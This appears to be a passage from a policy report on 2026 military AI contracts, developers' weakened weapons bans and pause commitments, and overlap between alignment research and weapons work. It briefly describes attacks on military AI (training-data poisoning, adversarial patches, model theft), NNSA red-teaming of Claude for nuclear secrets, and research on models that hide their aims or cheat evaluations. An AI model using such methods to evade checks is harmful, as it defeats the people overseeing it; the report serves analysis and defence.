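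These are good reasons not to build a weapon around Claude, but weaker reasons for the "all lawful uses" clause, because the clause does not make a model reliable. A contractual limit gives the supplier grounds to complain or end the contract, but it cannot stop a missile from launching. Refusals come from training, and developers cannot fully predict how their models behave, so a developer that accepts every lawful use may still deliver a model that refuses at the wrong moment. The military needs thorough testing to find such refusals, whatever the contract allows, and Hegseth had halved the office that oversees that testing.

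The Pentagon's complaint also grew beyond the two limits. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. But according to the court record, Anthropic had offered to drop all but two restrictions. He may have been describing the company's commercial terms, which could bind a contractor that buys Claude directly. If so, the contractors' problem was real, but Anthropic had already offered to solve it for Pentagon work.

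### Why a developer would refuse such a customer

A safety commitment is a promise to test, limit or halt a system under stated conditions. It has little value if the developer drops it whenever a powerful customer objects, because that is when the public most needs it. The same weakness would affect promises unrelated to weapons. If a company promises not to release a model that fails a safety test, and a government urgently wants that model, outsiders have to judge from the company's past conduct whether it will keep the promise.

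Developers also know things about their models that customers do not. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise set a maximum speed without claiming authority over air force operations. The comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons well but the limit on surveillance less well, because Amodei objected to surveillance partly on the grounds that the law permits too much, and in a democracy Congress should decide what the law permits.

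The parties were closer than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that it could replace Anthropic. Hegseth said he understood the company's concerns. They could not agree on whether Anthropic could remain a supplier and keep its limits. If the Pentagon had let the contract end, each side could have kept its principle, and Anthropic would have lost at most about $100 million a year.

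The designation raised that cost by an amount that is hard to measure. Before the first injunction, Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said the designation had cost it billions. Investors were less alarmed. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and the company went public in November at well over $1 trillion. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude. The dispute may have brought in some of the customers who replaced those Anthropic lost.

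### What became of the two limits

Anthropic kept both limits and lost the military business. Critics who expected a developer to give way completely were wrong about Anthropic, although it had conceded most of its other restrictions before the final confrontation. Its choice was also unusually easy in one respect, because it was growing so fast in civilian markets that it could do without the Pentagon. A company that earned half its revenue from defence contracts could not have made the same choice without risking its survival, and its directors would know what had happened to Anthropic.

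The limits did much less to restrain the military. By 1 May the Pentagon had cleared eight other companies to supply AI for its classified networks. Advocates of speed can fairly say that one company's refusal did not leave the armed forces without AI, though the NSA's interest in Mythos suggests that the replacements were worse at some tasks. The critics are also partly right, because competition moved the work to other suppliers, although it did not change Anthropic's terms.

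Anthropic also cannot confirm that the military respected the limits while they were in force. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and the monitoring built into the government version of Claude records risk scores that the company cannot read. Nothing in Lin's findings suggests a breach. But such a contractual limit depends on the customer's honesty, so it constrains commanders less than Hegseth implied and protects the public less than it may appear to.

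The case gives little reason to hope that military buyers will reward caution. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was not ready for use in autonomous weapons, which a buyer concerned with reliability should want to know. Hegseth could have accepted that warning and disputed only the limit on surveillance, but he treated both limits as an attempt to "seize veto power" over operations. Other suppliers now have a reason to keep similar doubts to themselves or express them only in private.

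Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could hold to its limits because it was free to stop selling, and an order under that law might have taken the choice away.

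## How developers' weapons policies and safety commitments have changed

Anthropic's refusal was an exception. Between 2024 and 2026, Google, OpenAI and Meta each dropped or relaxed a rule against military work. In the same period, several leading developers wrote safety policies that let them do less on safety if their competitors do less. Critics of arms competition need to show that military demand caused at least some of these changes. If commercial rivalry alone caused them, smaller military budgets would not reverse them. People who think military strength and safety support each other need examples of developers that supply the armed forces and still keep their safety commitments. Advocates of speed have less at stake, though their case is easier to make if the abandoned limits did little for safety.

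### From bans to contracts

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company gave up the work. Google then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, anything else designed mainly to injure people or help someone injure them, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google still offered to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

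Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. Google now promises to follow international law and to check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Outsiders could tell whether Google had broken its word by comparing a contract with the old list, but they cannot check Google's own weighing of benefits and risks in the same way.

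In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. It said some national security work fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

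Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade use in "military, warfare, nuclear industries". In November 2024 the company made an exception for American agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril (Deccan Herald, *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*). Clegg (2024), Meta's head of global affairs, argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that responsible use of open models would help the United States in "the global race for AI leadership". Anyone can download and alter Llama, so the ban had mostly restrained people who were willing to follow the licence. Days before the exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version.

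Elon Musk's xAI is not known to have promised to stay out of military work. It received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, less than two years after releasing its first model. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office, so the Pentagon's list of eight suppliers for its classified networks includes SpaceX rather than xAI.

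### What OpenAI and Google agreed to in 2026

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement for classified work late on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), he said the Pentagon had accepted safety limits much like Anthropic's. Google followed on 27 April with an amendment to an existing contract. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, but Google's terms are known only from press reports.

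| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | The model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance |
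| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it signed because it thinks the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

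OpenAI lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract bars the model from directing weapons only where existing rules require human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the contract may permit some of what the second red line forbids. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's rules even if the Pentagon later changes them, but the published extract specifies a dated version only for the directive.

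OpenAI relies more on how its models are deployed than on written restrictions. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee the work. A drone that loses its data link in battle cannot use a model in a distant data centre, so this arrangement rules out the weapons that most need to operate autonomously. It does not rule out weapons with a working link or programs that recommend targets to officers.

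These safeguards give OpenAI more control over a model in use than Anthropic ever had over Claude. If Hegseth's main fear was that a supplier might block a function during an operation, OpenAI's terms should have worried him more than Anthropic's did. He accepted them, perhaps because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and so had given up the right to object to a lawful mission.

Google conceded more, as its contract gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI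 as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). If the reports are accurate, he is probably right that the limits have little force, because Google must loosen its filters on request and cannot veto a lawful use.

Google has kept some limits of its own. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google can still decline to build a particular weapon, but it has much less say over how the military uses a general model it has already supplied.

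### Protests that no longer work

In 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Within hours, Google signed an agreement to do such work. Many of the petitioners worked at DeepMind, which builds the models, but they made up only about 0.3 per cent of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, compared with nearly 5 per cent for a petition in 2018. Google's competitors had already signed agreements, so a refusal would not have kept AI off the classified networks.

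Turner resigned in June and later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Kirsch argued that current models are "not robust enough" for classified military use and that Google can hardly monitor them after delivery. His objection is about reliability, much like Amodei's to autonomous weapons.

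DeepMind's British staff have also asked Google to recognise a union. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* reports that they want Google to restore its 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and that employees have channels for raising concerns (Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*).

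Three resignations will not weaken a company of Google's size. But if the people most worried about misuse are the ones who leave, military suppliers will gradually lose the employees most likely to notice and report problems. Safety researchers who leave may continue their work elsewhere, but without access to the models the military uses.

### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Developers' weapons policies cover what customers may do with a model. Their promises about catastrophic risk are in separate documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Several frameworks contain a clause about competitors.

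| Framework | What it provides if competitors are less careful |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google's own adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Meta treats a risk as critical only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
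| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are also careful |

OpenAI can use its clause only if it first confirms that the risk has changed, announces the adjustment, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than the rival. Google's clause has no such conditions. The company explained that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them. Protecting a model from theft, for example, achieves little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere. Meta's word "uniquely" has a similar effect, because a new model could fall below the threshold if an equally dangerous one is already on the market.

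The reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail across an industry. If five developers each conclude that their model adds little to the risk from the other four, all five may release models that none would have released if it were the only developer. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival's standard slows this decline in standards but sets no minimum.

### Whether Anthropic would pause alone

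Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained the strongest promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

The company rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

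- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so other developers were unlikely to face the same requirements.
- No company could meet the highest standards alone. A RAND study had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

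Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that can fully replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their standard.

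Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case that worries critics most. The second can also easily fail to apply without anyone intending it, because it depends on every competitor meeting the standard. If four competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, all four would succeed only 41 per cent of the time. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

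Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances. A revision in April made this explicit, and the current policy says the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its executives. If a major part of their case for going ahead is that other developers' models are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk assessment. The company must also acknowledge the absolute level of danger and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

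These clauses may soon matter. Anthropic disclosed in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. OpenAI is also openly trying to automate AI research, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace, which is the same reasoning as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. But in Gan's model, restraint by a single developer still makes a catastrophe less likely.

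Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of abandoning commitments, including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. An employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The documents support both accounts, but the 2025 summary left out the warning, and most readers would have taken the promise as firm. Anthropic withdrew the promise although it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

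Under the new policy, Anthropic must disclose more about the risks of its models but has promised less about how it will respond to them. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must obtain an outside review if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

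1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

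The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and it leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or set a testing method, so two companies could comply while meeting very different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

Published accounts of the accord mention no provision on military use. The accord covers four of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks: Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and, through xAI, SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The first layer would be hard to apply on a classified network, because a developer cannot monitor a deployed model without seeing how the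 customer uses it. OpenAI might be able to monitor its models through its own filters and cleared staff. Google would need the Pentagon's cooperation, and its auditor would need security clearances.

### What developers spend on safety

No frontier developer publishes a full safety budget. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, it said it was investing "more than ever" in AI research, products and safety, and mentioned more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety, but gave no spending figure. Headcounts and grants give a partial picture of the industry but do not show what share of its computing each company devotes to safety.

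In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Outside grants are easier to trace. OpenAI offered $10 million for alignment research in December 2023 and gave £5.6 million, about $7.5 million, to the British government's Alignment Project in 2026. Its non-profit foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money. In 2023, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and several philanthropists started a safety fund of just over $10 million. These grants show that companies kept paying for outside safety research while they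 took on military work, but they are too small to show whether safety became a higher or lower priority inside the companies.

### Military demand or commercial rivalry

Military demand best explains the 2026 contracts. In January, Hegseth told SpaceX employees that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (Hindustan Times' *AI vs humans in battlefield*). That month he also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. OpenAI and Google then accepted nearly identical wording. Google signed less than two months after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing.

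The money was probably not decisive for Google. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in one year, it would add only roughly 0.05 per cent to Alphabet's revenue of about $400 billion. Google may have cared more about its standing with a government that also buys cloud services, controls chip exports and brings antitrust cases, or its leaders may believe that democracies need military AI.

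The earlier changes to weapons policies fit this explanation less well. OpenAI dropped its military ban and Meta opened Llama to contractors under President Biden, when no official was threatening to exclude companies that kept limits. Google removed its pledge 11 months before Hegseth's order. The companies moved towards a growing military market before the Pentagon pushed them. Google and Meta also described their decisions as part of an international competition, so it is hard to separate national rivalry from the search for customers.

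Commercial rivalry explains the safety frameworks better than military work does. The competitor clauses of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refer to other AI developers, and a military request would not trigger any of them. OpenAI broke its promise of computing power before its first large Pentagon contract, while it was rushing to release new products.

Anthropic's case most clearly separates the effects of military pressure from those of competition. It published its weaker pause policy on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the Pentagon probably did not force the change. Hegseth was demanding an end to two limits on use, and Anthropic kept both, although refusing cost it billions. A complete rewrite of the policy must also have taken longer than the final days of the dispute. Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise because of what its competitors might do.

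Military rivalry could still have contributed indirectly. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety rules, and companies and officials have often cited China when opposing such rules. Without common regulation, each developer has to decide alone how cautious it can be while staying competitive.

Commercial rivalry in turn strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. If Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model, Hegseth would have had to accept its two limits, force it to sell or do without the model. Because eight other suppliers were willing to sign, he could punish Anthropic. Ending the military contracts would remove the demand for "any lawful use", but the competitor clauses would remain until all developers faced the same rules.

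## Whether safety research can be kept apart from weapons work

Developers that accept military work usually keep funding safety research, and armed forces can use much of what it produces. The argument that military strength and safety research support each other depends on this overlap, because otherwise the Pentagon has little reason to pay for work that protects civilians. Critics who want more alignment research need some of it to be separable from weapons work, or the money they ask for will also improve weapons. If much of the work that makes a model safe also makes it a better weapon, safety research slows development less than advocates of speed assume.

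### How alignment makes a weapon more usable

In one common way to align a chatbot, people compare pairs of its answers. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The procedure doesn't specify who compares the answers. If military officers do, and they prefer answers that carry out a commander's intent, the chatbot learns to give such answers.

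In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment research can also serve censorship. They cite a reported Chinese rule requiring developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Other developers use the same technique to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann do not discuss weapons and do not want alignment research to stop, but their reasoning applies to any user with their own aims, including a military. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already described research on people's control over AI as "inherently dual-use", meaning that it can be used for both good and harm.

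NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 order to the security agencies, is the plainest official statement of the overlap between safety research and weapons work. It defines steerability as shaping a system from the inside so that it pursues chosen objectives, a description an alignment researcher could also use for their own work. Under the order, the national security agencies choose the objectives. Trump wants them to prioritise research on steerability and controllability "in fulfillment of mission requirements", which include constitutional protections but also finding and striking targets.

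Military writers have borrowed the term "alignment" from AI safety researchers, along with their methods. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines an aligned system as one that keeps to the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement set by human commanders, and recommends reward modelling as a way to achieve this. It also warns that heavy constraints may make a system less effective, so the aims of safety research and weapons work overlap only partly.

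A more obedient weapon is safer each time a commander uses it, but commanders may then use it more often. Suppose a drone marks the wrong target on 4 per cent of its flights, and a cautious army flies it 50 times. It makes two errors. If researchers halve the error rate and the army then flies it 200 times, it makes four. The research still reduces total harm if the 150 extra flights replace attacks that would have gone wrong more than about 1.3 per cent of the time. Whether alignment work saves lives in war therefore depends partly on what the army would have used instead.

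Developers cannot easily reserve a method for civilian use. An army that holds a copy of a finished model can retrain it or change its written instructions. Ball and Hackemann note that retraining takes far less computing than building a model, and that changing the instructions takes almost none.

### DARPA's tests of battlefield AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, runs a programme called ASIMOV to find out whether anyone can measure how well an autonomous weapon follows human ethical norms. It awarded seven contracts, with recipients including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). For the programme, the contractors build simulated scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty, but not weapons or the software that controls them. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

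Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, published a working example. They acknowledge DARPA's money without naming the programme, but one of ASIMOV's contractors, Kitware, helped develop the test, so it probably came out of ASIMOV. The test has four steps:

1. Experts break five Pentagon principles for AI, such as reliability, into 135 things a simulator can record. One is whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.
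2. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for the simulator, and other software produces thousands of variants with different weather, terrain and numbers of bystanders.
3. Each variant gets a difficulty from 0 to 100, set by its easiest condition. A flight in thick fog but almost no rain counts as easy, which keeps a drone from earning a high rating too cheaply.
4. The drone flies the mission. It receives one score for the difficulty of the tests it passed and another, called confidence, for the share it passed.

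Diller and colleagues tried this on a small simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 variants. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemy forces and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy scenarios. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The finding is useful because the drone would have passed a test of recognition alone.

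A hurried buyer could miss a weakness in the scoring. In the team's worked example, a drone first passes tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30, the lowest of them. On the next run it fails the easiest test and scores 50, because failures do not count towards the difficulty score. Confidence falls from 100 to 67 per cent, which reflects the failure, but a buyer who looked only at the difficulty score would prefer the worse performance.

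Civilians could use the method too, since a delivery drone has to behave well around people, but they would have to redo the breakdown into measurable parts, which Diller and colleagues call highly labour-intensive. The test can also become part of the weapon. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) gives a way to score ethical choices in simulated operations, then suggests that an autonomous system could run the same calculation before deciding whether to fire.

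SABER, another DARPA programme, deals with enemy attacks on military AI. Researchers have shown, mostly under controlled conditions, that an attacker can corrupt a model's training data, stick a patterned patch on an object so that a camera system misreads it, or steal a copy of the model. DARPA considers the risks on a real battlefield "largely unknown". It wants a standing team that attacks the military's own AI and measures the effect on the mission. Its call for bids, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers autonomous ground and air systems. DARPA reports that Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, is especially concerned about enemies who combine several methods.

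DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER by early December 2026. It has a reason to keep the best ones secret, because a patch that hides a truck from an American drone may also hide it from a Chinese one. An earlier DARPA programme on deceiving AI, called GARD, released its testing software, so civilians may get SABER's tools even if they never see its findings. But neither ASIMOV nor SABER is mainly about a model that hides its aims from its developers, the problem that worries many alignment researchers most.

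### The nuclear laboratories

The NNSA and its laboratories maintain American warheads, run frontier models for weapons science, and test whether such models leak nuclear secrets. In one project, the safety testing and the military use were hard to tell apart.

NNSA staff began trying to extract dangerous information from Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested a newer version. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, and Axios expected similar partnerships with other agencies to follow. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in such environments. The work to protect the public from bomb-makers therefore also helped bring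 a commercial model into secret government work.

The filter that came out of the project caught 94.8 per cent of weapons queries in its test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 artificial prompts. If there were 300, about 220 would have concerned weapons, and the filter would have missed about 11. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA examples, and the agency checked the filter's labels. The company then adjusted the filter and repeated the cycle. Because Anthropic tuned the filter on feedback about prompts like these, it may do less well on queries that nobody at the NNSA thought of. In live use, the filter caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, but the company does not give a number.

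OpenAI's models do more direct work for the weapons programme. In January 2025 the company and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a partnership on "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*. NNSA (2025) reported that by August OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3 and said that researchers from all the NNSA laboratories share Venado.

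One use of Venado is studying how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so its scientists need other evidence that the plutonium in old warheads still works. This research can count as safety work because it reduces the risk of an unpredictable warhead, but it also keeps the weapons usable. OpenAI's usage policy banned weapons development at the time, and research on existing warheads was a borderline case. The laboratories do not publish how they divide the model's time between preventing proliferation and maintaining the stockpile.

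The Genesis Mission has extended such work across the Department of Energy. Trump launched it in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, and NSPM-11 directs the department to use it for national security missions as well. Seven of its first 26 research challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Three of the seven are protective: detecting a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing recovered material to its source, and spotting signs of proliferation in satellite images and other data. The other four support the arsenal:

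- searching decades of records from weapons tests and experiments;
- scheduling and steering experiments that film imploding mock warhead materials;
- planning safety at hazardous plants, partly to speed up production;
- passing designs more quickly from the people who design warheads to those who make them.

None of these gives AI a role in deciding whether to launch a weapon. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, told the magazine that nobody in the military wants that. He was more worried that officials would treat AI as an oracle when they assess a possible attack.

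According to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025), 24 companies signed memorandums in December 2025 to support Genesis. They include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The memorandums cover a broad science programme, so signing one does not mean that a company's models are used for warhead work, but outsiders cannot tell which companies' models are. NIST joined Genesis in August 2026 through its centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

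### From "safety" to "security" at the testing institutes

The American and British governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing institutes in 2025, but the new names do not reliably indicate how the institutes' work changed.

| | Change of name | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2025 | AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute | Dropped bias and free speech; added criminal misuse; later expanded alignment funding |
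| United States, June 2025 | AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks; took on resisting foreign regulation |
| United States, June 2026 | None | Officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its test results |
| United States, autumn 2026 | "AI" to "Super Intelligence" | None because of the name; the White House planned to take over three senior staff |

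When the British government renamed its institute, it also announced that the institute would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. This brought the institute closer to the armed forces, but it kept working on alignment and launched the Alignment Project five months later.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the 2025 renaming of the AI Safety Institute by complaining about censorship and regulation in the name of national security, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Supporters of AI regulation were relieved, and a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The institute's testing has largely continued. The centre still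 examines unreleased models, and experts from other agencies contribute through a national security taskforce that dates from November 2024, before the renaming. NIST says that its agreements with developers now support testing in classified environments.

The centre's purpose has changed more than its tests have. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include comparing American systems with those of adversaries, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and securing American dominance of international standards. The list does not mention alignment, though some of the centre's research, such as a study of models that cheat on evaluations, is closely related to it.

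Openness suffered most. In June 2026 Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its reports. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in a letter to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Some publication has continued. The centre has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. If this pattern holds, the public will learn how the government tests models and how Chinese models perform, but not what the government finds in American ones.

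The evidence on staffing mostly concerns the centre's leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the official who oversees the centre took over temporarily, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Those two had been helping to manage the centre since the spring. The move could give testers more influence over policy, but it would also put them under one of the officials who reportedly stopped them from publishing.

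NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which advises on testing, had grown to about 280 members when it dropped "Safety" from its title in 2026. It now has groups on subjects such as risks and chemical and biological security. The name change does not show whether the consortium's safety work shrank, and outsiders cannot check because NIST had never published records of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

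### Subsidy, expertise and what can be separated

Whether safety research subsidizes the military, as some critics claim, depends on what armed forces would have had without it. Developers already train models to follow instructions because customers pay for that, so another university paper on the subject adds little to what the Pentagon can buy. The criticism is stronger for research that the market neglects, such as work on detecting whether a model conceals its aims. Commanders need to know this as much as civilians do, and without the research neither may find out. Safety researchers also consider this some of their most valuable work, so they cannot avoid the problem by choosing more important topics.

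If researchers publish their safety work, however, it does not favour any one army, because Chinese engineers can read it too. Every army would then probably trust its AI somewhat more, with fewer accidents per weapon and perhaps more weapons in the field.

The argument that military agencies supply money and knowledge researchers could not get elsewhere is strongest for nuclear weapons. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even when a private person works them out, so a company cannot simply hire a physicist to write realistic test questions. Only the National Nuclear Security Administration could tell Anthropic what to look for. The argument is weaker for biology, where universities hold much of the expertise, and weaker still for alignment, where weapons laboratories can offer computers and money but no secret knowledge.

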